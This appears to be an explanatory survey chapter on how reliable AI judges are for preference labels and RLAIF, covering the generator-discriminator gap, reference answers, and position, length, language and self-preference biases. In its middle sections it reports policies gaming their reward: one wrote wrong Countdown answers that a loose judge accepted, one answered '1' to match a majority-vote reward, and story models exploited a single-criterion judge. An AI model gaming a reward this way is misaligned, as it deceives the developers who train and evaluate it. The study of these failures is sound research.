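A judge has more chances to make a mistake when an answer is long. If an answer has 50 steps and the judge assesses each one correctly 98% of the time, it gets all 50 right only 36% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Many of those mistakes won't change the label, but wrongly flagging a single step can be enough to make the judge reject a correct answer. Long reports also have qualities that can't be judged from any single passage, such as good organisation, full coverage and consistency between sections.

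*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with experts on outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens, while earlier benchmarks mostly used answers of a few hundred tokens. In a new set of 640 research reports, GPT-5.2 matched the experts' preferences 36% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44% and GLM-5.1 51%.

The scoring method may explain part of this poor result. Each judge rated one report at a time, and the researchers inferred its preferences by comparing the ratings. If a judge gave two reports the same rating, this counted as an error unless the experts had also called a tie. A judge that read both reports together might distinguish them better.

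Chen and colleagues also gave the judges a rubric (a list of criteria) or reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The table shows the same three judges' accuracy range on three other parts of the benchmark.

| What the judge assessed | No help | Rubric | Reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of research reports (an older set of 200) | 47–60% | 71–72% | 56–69% |
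| Whether a long chain of reasoning ends in the right answer | 60–71% | 56–69% | 82–89% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 41–51% | 39–48% | 44–48% |

The rubric helped most with the reports, and the reference material helped most with correctness. Neither made the judges reliable on insight, where they chose between two reviews no better than chance. Judges can use a correct answer to determine whether a conclusion is right, but an expert's review is only one example of insight.

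### Matters of taste

To isolate taste, *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, and screened out factual errors, serious grammatical errors and large differences in length. Three trained annotators scored the texts in each pair for creative quality. Fourteen AI judges picked the higher-scoring text only 53.9% of the time on average.

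Ying and colleagues call this average indistinguishable from chance, but individual judges differed considerably. On 1,200 English pairs, guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. Nine of the fourteen judges scored above that range, led by Doubao 1.5 Pro at 68.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%. On English scripts, thirteen judges scored below 50%, which looks more like a shared taste that differs from the annotators' than like random guessing. However, the percentages imply that there were only about 23 script pairs.

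The human labels are also less reliable than they seem, because some probably record a two-to-one split. A pair qualified if at least two of the three annotators favoured the same text, but two always agree when all three choose between two texts. The rule therefore excludes only some pairs with ties, although pairs also needed a minimum gap in scores.

Still, the labels are far from arbitrary, since one small reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring matched 81.8% of them in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues credit this design, but two other models of the same kind matched only 50% to 63%, so something else about the best one must matter.

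Newer judges have not solved the problem. When Chen and colleagues retested 263 of these pairs in both answer orders, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58% and GLM-5.1 59%. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57% but did not improve the other two.

A judge can also miss how people's preferences change with context. In *LLMAdBench*, readers compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They liked unmarked advertisements best late in the answer and those labelled "sponsored" best after the answer. Seven of the eight general-purpose judges preferred the end in both cases. Individual readers often disagreed, but when the researchers split the data into random halves, both halves gave almost the same preferences between positions, so the judges had missed a stable human preference.

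An individual's taste is even harder to reproduce. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B copy nine experts' individual scores for business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Without adaptation, the model exactly matched 2% of one expert's scores and 34% of another's. With the best method for each expert, it exactly matched between 23% and 46% of their scores. It did better on qualities it could judge from the proposal itself than on those that required outside knowledge or a value judgement.

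In one method, Lin and colleagues edited the model using a description of the expert's background. Adding the criteria that the expert claimed to use lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. They suggest that expert judgement is partly tacit, and that the experts may have rationalised their scores, since they wrote down their criteria afterwards. The size of the model could also explain the drop, since two small models in Nakamura and colleagues' study did worse with a longer codebook.

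### Agreement by type of task

Judges do better when they can compare a text with a fixed standard. In *M-GATE* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated translations, with the judges working only from English text that had been translated into another language and back. The judges' average rating correlated with the people's average at 0.78, while the ratings of two individual people correlated at about 0.71. By the formula above, one more person's ratings would correlate with the average of three people at 0.79, and the average of a second panel of three people should reach 0.88. The three judges together therefore did about as well as one additional person.

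The table below brings together results from 2025 and 2026. The measures differ, so figures are comparable at most within a row.

| Task | Judge and humans | Humans with each other | Judge | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating translations | 0.78 (correlation of averages) | 0.71 (correlation) | Average of three judges | 2026 | *M-GATE* |
| Scoring behaviours in emotional support | 0.63–0.72 (kappa, with the average of two experts) | 0.40–0.80 (kappa) | Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | Chi and colleagues |
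| Checking medical answers against criteria | 55–75% | 55–75% | GPT-4.1 | 2026 | Borgohain and Mariathas |
| Comparing professional work | 65.7% | 70.8% | Grader based on GPT-5 | 2025 | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Choosing the better argument for a plastics ban | 72% (with the majority) | 56% | GPT-5-mini | 2026 | Bamberger and colleagues |
| Choosing the better creative text | 53–59% | – | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
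| Comparing research reports (ties count) | 36–51% | – | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| Choosing where an advertisement goes (ties count) | 44–50% | – | Eight general-purpose judges | 2026 | *LLMAdBench* |

AI judges are weaker than experts on professional work, where experts agree with each other more than with the judges. They also do poorly on creative writing and advertisements, where small models trained on preference data predicted the human labels better than general-purpose judges did. For research reports, the cause of the low agreement is unclear without a figure for how often experts agree with each other.

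On medical criteria and on endorsing in emotional support, the experts disagree with each other as much as the judge disagrees with them. The same is true of people judging the arguments about plastics. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, a 56% agreement rate between two people would mean that a single person sides with the majority about 67% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5-mini did.

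## Judging answers the judge could not have produced

On specialist work, a judge often has to compare answers that it could not have written. If it could recognise only the answers it would have given, RLAIF could bring a weaker policy up to the judge's level but no further. Whether the policy can improve beyond that level depends on the judge's generator-discriminator gap, the difference between its skill at producing answers and its skill at judging them.

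### Measuring the gap

Producing and judging are hard to compare because guessing helps only with judging. A model that can't solve an equation will almost never write the right solution, but it will pick the right one of two solutions half the time. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, avoid this problem by measuring both abilities on the model's own answers:

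generation accuracy = chance that a single answer from the model is correct

selection accuracy = chance that the answer picked from n of the model's answers is correct

The gap is positive if selection accuracy is higher. A model that picks at random has a gap of zero, because a randomly picked answer is no better than a single attempt.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and writes two independent answers. Both are right 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time, so the choice between them matters only in the other 48%. If the model picks the right answer in 75% of those mixed pairs, its selection accuracy is 16% + (0.75 × 48%) = 52%, and the gap is 12 points. If it picks the right answer in only 40% of them, its selection accuracy is about 35% and the gap is about −5 points. Even perfect selection would reach only 64%, because both answers are sometimes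 wrong.

In RLAIF, the judge and the policy may be different models. The same comparison still works if the policy writes the answers and the judge picks among them.

### Two findings under one name

Researchers have found that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but also that models produce answers better than they check them. These findings seem to contradict each other.

The number puzzle Countdown shows why checking an answer can be easier than finding one. To make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, a solver has to search for a combination such as (7 × 3) − 2, which takes only two steps to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on this puzzle using verdicts from a frozen copy of the same model. With a carefully written judge prompt, the trained model improved about as much as it did with an exact checker. With three looser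 prompts, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

One experiment used a judge that was weaker than the model it trained. GPT-4o, the judge, solved 42% of the problems in a university integration contest, while the model solved 50% before training. After training on GPT-4o's verdicts, the model solved 67%. GPT-4o had no answer key, but it could check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it.

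Earlier results were mixed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Jiang and colleagues then found in *Self-[In]Correct* (2024) that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing one. The later success on Countdown and integrals doesn't overturn these results, because both tasks are unusually easy to check.

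*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) made the strongest case that models are better at producing answers than at judging them. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, including dialogue and summarisation. On 10 of them, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the correct answer from a list. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

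Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose a person and a model each solve 60% of a set of problems. When shown one right and one wrong solution, the model picks the right one 85% of the time and the person 97%. The model may select well enough to improve its own answers, but it makes five times as many labelling errors as the person. A positive gap therefore doesn't mean that a judge will reproduce human labels.

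Those experiments used models from 2023. The gap also changes as a model learns. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open-weight models on paraphrases of them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact and to say whether true and false versions of it were correct. The models could do neither after little exposure, and most could do both after enough. In between, they could recognise a fact they couldn't yet state.

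GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could mostly recall recent and widely reported events as well as recognise them, but they never fully reached that point with the lottery numbers. A judge can therefore be useful on facts it can't recall, but not on very obscure ones, because it can't recognise the right answer to those either.

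A judge may also fail to prefer a current answer over an outdated one if it checks each separately. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the original answer with a new one in later training, the models stated the new answer but confirmed both as correct. A judge with this problem might do better by first answering the question itself.

Davidson and colleagues separate these factual gaps from computational ones, as in Countdown, and aesthetic ones, where a model recognises better writing than it can produce. Aesthetic gaps are the hardest to establish because there is no correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred the picked stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number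 of stories and was larger for the larger model.

But this is weak evidence about human taste, because GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on creative texts in Chen and colleagues' test. A later test with human annotators, described below, is more convincing.

### How the gap can vanish in training

Motwani and colleagues prove that the benefit of letting a judge pick between two answers is the product of two quantities:

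gap = variation in quality × ranking skill

Variation is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers to the same prompt. Ranking skill is the judge's chance of picking the better answer, minus the 50% it would get by guessing, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. In the earlier example, answers score 1 or 0, and two answers differ 48% of the time, so variation is 0.48. When they differ, the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, so its skill is 0.25. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.25 gives the same gap of 12 points.

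The proof is short. Let d be the difference in quality between two answers, and q the judge's chance of picking the better one. Compared with a random choice, picking the better answer gains d/2 and picking the worse one loses d/2. The expected gain is therefore

q × d/2 − (1 − q) × d/2 = d × (q − 1/2).

Averaging this over all pairs gives the gap. Motwani and colleagues also show that, in an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a small training step improves the policy in proportion to the gap, so a negative gap makes the policy worse.

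The weighting can hide poor judgement on close pairs. Suppose half of all pairs differ by 0.4 in quality, and the judge ranks 90% of them correctly. The other half differ by only 0.1, and the judge ranks 40% of those correctly.

| | Variation | Ranking skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at the start | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| After training, only close pairs remain | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.010 |

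At first, the judge improves the policy because the large differences dominate. Once the policy stops writing clearly bad answers, the same judge begins to make it worse. The judge's initial 65% agreement on all pairs would not have predicted this decline.

If the policy learns to give the same answer every time, its answers no longer vary and selecting among them cannot help. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model whenever its answer matched the most common of its 32 answers to the same problem. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the third, which was the hardest, accuracy rose for several hundred steps and then collapsed because the model had learned to end nearly every response with the answer 1, which always matched the majority.

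A judge can lose its ability to rank answers even when the answers still vary, because it can no longer tell which is better or because the policy has learned to exploit its mistakes. Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories that did well on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

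The solution was to add a new criterion every 100 steps, while a frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The judge therefore helped train a policy that wrote better than the judge could, but it relied on a list of criteria that people had written.

### When the judge has to solve the problem

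Checking an answer can be as hard as producing one. To decide whether an answer about lease accounting is right, a judge may have to work out the answer itself. A simple model illustrates what happens when the judge has no other way to check, though it does not estimate how any real judge behaves.

One candidate answer is right and the other is wrong. The judge solves the problem with probability s, and then picks the right candidate. If it fails, its own answer matches the wrong candidate with probability m, and it picks that one. Otherwise its answer matches neither, and it guesses. Its accuracy is

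s + (1 − s)(1 − m) / 2.

| Judge solves the problem (s) | Its failed answer matches the wrong candidate (m) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 94% |
| 90% | 50% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 58% |
| 30% | 50% | 47.5% |

In the last row, the judge is less accurate than a coin flip, as it is whenever s is below m / (1 + m). That threshold is 17% if m is 20% and 33% if m is 50%. Shared mistakes hardly matter when the judge usually solves the problem, but they determine whether its labels are useful when it usually fails.

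The seating problem shows how m can be high, because a judge can easily make the same oversight as whoever wrote the wrong answer. Common misconceptions raise m, and training the judge and policy on similar data might too. If the judge also favoured its own wrong answer because of its style, it would make more errors.

If the first row describes 90% of samples and the last row the other 10%, the judge is still right 89% of the time overall.

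The model leaves out the ability to check an answer without solving the problem. Suppose that a judge that fails to solve it can still find the mistake in the wrong candidate with probability c, and otherwise behaves as before. Accuracy becomes

s + (1 − s) × [c + (1 − c)(1 − m) / 2].

With c at 40%, accuracy in the last row rises from 47.5% to 68.5%. In Countdown, c is close to 100%, so a judge can be reliable on puzzles it can't solve.

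Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on solving the problem. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Experts marked a response wrong if it contained a single error, and the researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts did not reach a clear verdict.

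Five of the models then judged pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. They agreed closely with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. When GPT-4o, the strongest of them on the finance questions, used its own answer as a guide, its kappa was only 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. The same situation occurs in the worked model, and it is also a risk when a prompt tells the judge to draft its own answer first, as GPT-4.1's prompt did in Yorke's study.

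The judge's failure to solve a problem may not be the only reason for these errors. Wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o can't solve are probably also more convincing, which would make them harder to detect even for a judge that had the solution.

### What a reference answer adds

A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself, only to decide which candidate agrees with the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that references written by experts improved all five judges and recovered much of the agreement lost on questions the judges couldn't answer. With an expert's reference, a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

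The reference has to be correct. To compare different kinds of references, the researchers used questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so its answers could also serve as references.

| Reference shown to the judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
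| An expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

A correct reference answer from a model was nearly as useful as an expert's, but a wrong one was much worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong results or invalid reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions.

Newer judges also benefit on questions with definite answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 reasoning problems, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and asked judges to mark each response separately.

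| Judge | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Giving a judge the correct answer helped more than using a much larger model. Qwen3 4B with the correct answer beat Qwen3 235B without it by almost 12 points. But the smallest Llama gained nothing, so a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from a reference.

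Comparing a response with a reference can itself be difficult. Yan and colleagues built a harder set from 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two, despite being given the correct answer. The best judges reached 87.9% accuracy. Qwen3 32B scored 71.8%, barely more than the 70.9% it would have got by rejecting every response. It was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five judges used to choose the set, but GPT-4o was not among them and scored only 72.6%. Typical mistakes included rejecting a correct list because its items were in a different order and treating equivalent formulas as different.

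The evidence is mixed on whether a reference text helps AI judges assess open-ended writing. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge given both a rubric and a high-quality reference text ranked pairs of complete pieces the same way people did 92% of the time. This fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference, little better than guessing. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a human-written reference made the judge less accurate, but that judge was looking for errors in single sentences rather than ranking whole texts.

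References may add little when the judge already has enough knowledge. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 48 tasks with human scores. A prompt with an expert's reference matched or slightly outperformed a plain prompt, while one that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning did worst. This fits the worked model, in which a reference helps little when s is high, but 48 tasks are too few to detect small differences.

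Expert references are expensive, so developers might prefer to collect a few human labels and use them to correct a judge's errors statistically. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such methods can save at most half of the human labels needed to measure the model's performance. A weaker judge can still help train a better policy, as GPT-4o did with integrals, but the developer will need many human labels to measure the improvement.

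### References that contradict the judge

A reference can correct a judge only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets, where each question had a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a false one, such as the name of a different person, and told the judges to grade by the reference provided, so an answer that matched the false reference should have counted as correct.

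| Judge | Largest fall in accuracy on any dataset |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 points |

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Judges were particularly likely to reject answers that matched the false reference. They were more likely to accept a plausible replacement than a random one, and they followed references more closely on fast-changing topics than on long-established facts.

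Prompting only partly helped GPT-4o. Stricter instructions reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. When the replacements were plausible, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss on all four datasets. GPT-5 followed even absurd references almost every time in tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, which suggests that the problem is not the fundamental limitation of AI judges that they describe.

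The judges in *No Free Labels* became much less accurate when they saw a wrong reference, which suggests that they often followed it instead of rejecting it. This is possibly because they had no firm answer of their own to the finance questions, whereas the false science references contradicted facts that the judges knew well.

For preference labels, the more important case is when a true reference contradicts a mistaken judge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this indirectly, using questions that each judge had answered wrongly. They compared how well each judge graded with the original reference and with its own wrong answer as the reference, and found almost no difference. The judges may have had low confidence in their wrong answers, so a true reference was enough to override them.

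The risk may be greater when the reference contains a local exception to a well-known rule. Suppose a clinic treats 37.5°C as a fever, while most medical texts use 38°C. A judge that has learned the usual threshold may reject an answer that follows the clinic's protocol, even when the protocol is in its prompt.

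## Biases that decide close comparisons

A judge has to give a verdict even when it can't tell which of two answers is better, and something other than quality may then decide the verdict. A *bias* is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something that shouldn't count, such as the order of the answers, their length or the model that wrote them. Averaging several runs reduces decoding noise, which changes verdicts in both directions, but it doesn't remove a bias, which pushes them the same way every time.

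A judge can be very consistent and still badly biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts most reliably, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but was also among the most biased towards one position. Part of its consistency came from choosing the same position on every run.

### Why a small push matters most on hard samples

A simple way to model a bias is to add a fixed push to the difference in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, describe a judge's bias towards its own answers this way, and the same formula works for other biases:

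P(judge prefers A) = σ( quality gap + push )

The quality gap is A's quality minus B's. Both terms are in *log-odds*, which the logistic function σ converts to probabilities. A probability p has log-odds log( p / (1 − p) ), so 50% is 0 and 95% is 2.94. The table shows the effect of a push of 0.5.

| Probability of choosing A without bias | With a push towards A | With a push towards B |
|---|---|---|
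| 95% | 97% | 92% |
| 75% | 83% | 65% |
| 60% | 71% | 48% |
| 50% | 62% | 38% |

The push moves a clear case by 2 or 3 percentage points and an evenly balanced one by 12. It can change which answer the judge favours only if the unbiased probability is between 38% and 62%. For a small push, the change in probability is roughly p × (1 − p) × push, where p is the unbiased probability and the push is measured in log-odds. This change is about five times as large at 50% as at 95%.

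A developer who tests a judge on clear cases will therefore find little bias. The same judge will look more biased on closely matched answers, even though its underlying bias is equally strong, so bias figures from different datasets are hard to compare.

### Position

To detect position bias, researchers give the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same answer both times, its verdict is consistent. If it picks whichever answer appears first both times, or whichever appears second, its verdict depends on position.

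*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent on 82% of pairs and Claude 3 Haiku on 57%. Noise explains little of the best judges' inconsistency, since they gave their most common verdict at least 95% of the time when the researchers repeated a prompt with the answers in the same order. The bias also varied by task, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench.

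As the logistic example predicts, Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the answers were close in quality. However, they measured closeness by the judges' own verdicts, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for either side. If a judge is inconsistent on 60 of 100 questions, the measured win rate must fall between 30% and 70%, so the two models will look fairly close however much they really differ in quality. Some of the relationship therefore comes from how closeness was measured, and human ratings of closeness would have tested it better.

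Position bias tends to be weaker in more capable judges, but it was still large in several recently tested models. In Jha's study of MultiPref, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the preference on 44.6% of samples for one Qwen judge, 24.5% for another and 23.7% for Gemma 4. Jha calls a verdict from a single order "close to a coin flip" on this task. That description fits the first judge, since a coin flip would reverse at most half the time, but it is too harsh for the other two.

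Some judges do worse than random guessing on this measure. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Random verdicts with no position bias would be inconsistent at most 67% of the time, even with ties allowed, so noise alone can't explain Llama 3 8B's rate.

Judges also differ in how strongly they favour one position. *BayesJudge* compared three judges on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first answer, so no single correction would work for every judge.

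Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did for their AI labels, prevents position bias from determining which response wins. If the quality gap is g and the position bias is b, the judge prefers A with probability σ(g + b) when A is in the favoured position and σ(g − b) when it isn't. For any b, the average is above 50% when g is positive and below 50% when g is negative. But a strong bias still weakens the label by moving the average closer to 50%. With a gap of 0.4 and a bias of 2, the two probabilities are 92% and 17%, which average 54%, whereas an unbiased judge would have given 60%.

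Averaging can't supply information the judge lacks. In the coat example, a judge without information about the shop's return policy has no basis for favouring 14 days or 30, so position decides the label unless the answers are swapped. Averaging over the swap gives an uninformative 50%, which does less harm in training but still doesn't show which answer is correct. If the judge has misread the answers and g has the wrong sign, the average will be wrong too.

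Jha's first judge gave the same verdict in both response orders on 1,383 of 2,500 samples. Even on those, it matched the crowd majority only 54% of the time and the expert majority 47%, with ties as a possible label. Position bias does not explain these mismatches, since the order did not change the verdict, but disagreement among the annotators accounts for some of them.

Scoring one answer at a time doesn't fully avoid position bias. A judge that picks a score from a written scale is still choosing from a list, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found the bias in that choice across six judges and four datasets.

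### Length and style

Researchers can isolate position because they can put the same answer in either place. Length and style belong to the answer itself, which makes their effect much harder to separate from quality. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow

P(judge prefers A) = σ( (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B) ).

If every answer's quality rises by 0.1 for each unit of length and b falls by 0.1, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. A researcher therefore can't tell from the verdicts, however many they collect, whether the judge rewards length or longer answers really are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about presentation in general, and argues that any correction needs either an assumption from outside the data or a study designed to separate bias from quality.

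*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took the second approach. Its benchmark, LLMBar, contains pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the adversarial part, the worse answer has surface qualities that make it look better. For example, a user might ask for the names of three rivers in Spain. One answer lists three names, and the other is a lively, well-organised paragraph about the country's mountains. The right label is clear, so a judge that picks the paragraph has probably given more weight to style than to the instruction.

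GPT-4 chose the right answer in 73.1% of the adversarial pairs with a plain prompt, where guessing would give 50%. A prompt with explicit rules, evaluation metrics and a reference answer raised this to 82.8%. Small judges still often misjudge these pairs. With *VERA* (2026), a method for updating judges periodically, an 8-billion-parameter judge reached 65.0% and a 14-billion-parameter judge reached 70.2%. The best alternatives in the study reached 59.6% and 57.1%, respectively. Both judges are far smaller than the leading models, so their scores don't show how well the strongest judges of 2026 would do.

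Evidence on length alone is less clear. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 pairs of long answers on which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of them, or 59%, people preferred the shorter answer and GPT-4o the longer one. This suggests a bias towards length only if people preferred the shorter answer less often across all pairs. If they preferred it in 59% of all pairs too, errors unrelated to length would produce the same split.

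*AudioJudge* (2025) tests length bias more cleanly, using spoken answers that people had rated as equally good. When one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other, every judge favoured the longer answer more often than the shorter one. The bias barely affected the ranking of models, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular model benefited. But a developer who used these judges to produce preference labels would get a false preference on many of the ties.

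*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested 15 judges and found a strong bias towards longer answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones. A developer who uses a cheap judge therefore has more reason to test for this bias.

### When people also prefer longer answers

*AudioJudge* cites earlier evidence that both humans and AI judges prefer longer answers when the content is otherwise equal. In Lee and colleagues' study, the trained policies' advantage with human raters shrank after a correction for length. A judge that favours long answers may therefore be reproducing human labels correctly, including the raters' mistakes.

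An AI judge reproduces human preferences best when its bias towards longer answers equals people's, but it picks the better answer most reliably when it has no length bias. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.3 in log-odds, and people's bias towards the longer one is 0.5. People then choose the longer answer 55% of the time. A judge with the same bias agrees with the majority, while a judge with no length bias favours the shorter answer and is scored as wrong on the benchmark.

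Removing a judge's length bias can therefore improve its labels while lowering its agreement with people. Whether a developer should remove it depends on what the labels are for. A developer building a product that users will rate may want to keep people's preference for longer answers, but one who wants concise, accurate answers won't, and should be careful about choosing a judge by its agreement with crowd workers.

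Extra length can be useful, since a longer answer may contain a warning the reader needs. A judge that shares a crowd's taste for length could still disagree with specialists, such as the dietitians and psychologists who preferred short answers in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

### Language and fluency

Language is easier to test because translation changes the language but keeps the content nearly the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

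In one experiment, one answer was in English and the other was not. The researchers calculated

preference for English = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct.

A judge that chose only by content would be about equally accurate whether the right answer was in English or Swahili. If a judge instead picked the right answer 85% of the time when it was in English and 65% of the time when it was in Swahili, its average accuracy of 75% would not show the 20-point gap in favor of English.

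Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, their preferences varied. Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use, almost always leaned towards English, while the multilingual judge M-Prometheus 14B almost always leaned towards the question's language. GPT-5.1 received the answers in only one order because of cost, so position bias may have affected its results.

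The language bias may arise because judges prefer familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each successive token easy to predict. When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, lower perplexity went with a stronger preference, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. When two pairs had the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favoured an English answer more if the other answer was in Chinese than if both were in English. Familiarity therefore explains at most part of the language bias.

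Judges also made more mistakes when both answers were in the same less familiar language. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did little better than chance. These mistakes reflect a lack of ability rather than a bias towards one answer. Zhou and colleagues found that, in most cases, the language of the answers lowered accuracy more than the language of the question did. The gap between languages was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business, which depend more on culture.

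Most preference data pairs two answers in the same language, so a judge's preference for English will rarely decide a label. Poor understanding of the language is a greater risk, because a judge that can't read Yoruba well has little evidence of which Yoruba answer is better, and any position or length bias has more influence on its choice.

### A judge's own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it or a related model wrote. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues couldn't establish whether their judges had this bias. A judge that usually picks its own answers may write better ones, and rewriting an answer in another model's style to test for the bias can change the answer's quality.

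Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied judges' preference for their own answers using mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven open-weight models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, the researchers could tell whether a judge's preference for its own was justified.

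Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B preferred their own answer in such a pair, they were right about 97% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.2 3B. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of question.

The harmful cases are those in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right:

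harmful self-preference = share of these pairs in which the judge still prefers its own answer.

Stronger models tended to do worse on this measure, especially in mathematics and factual questions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 33% for Llama 3.2 3B.

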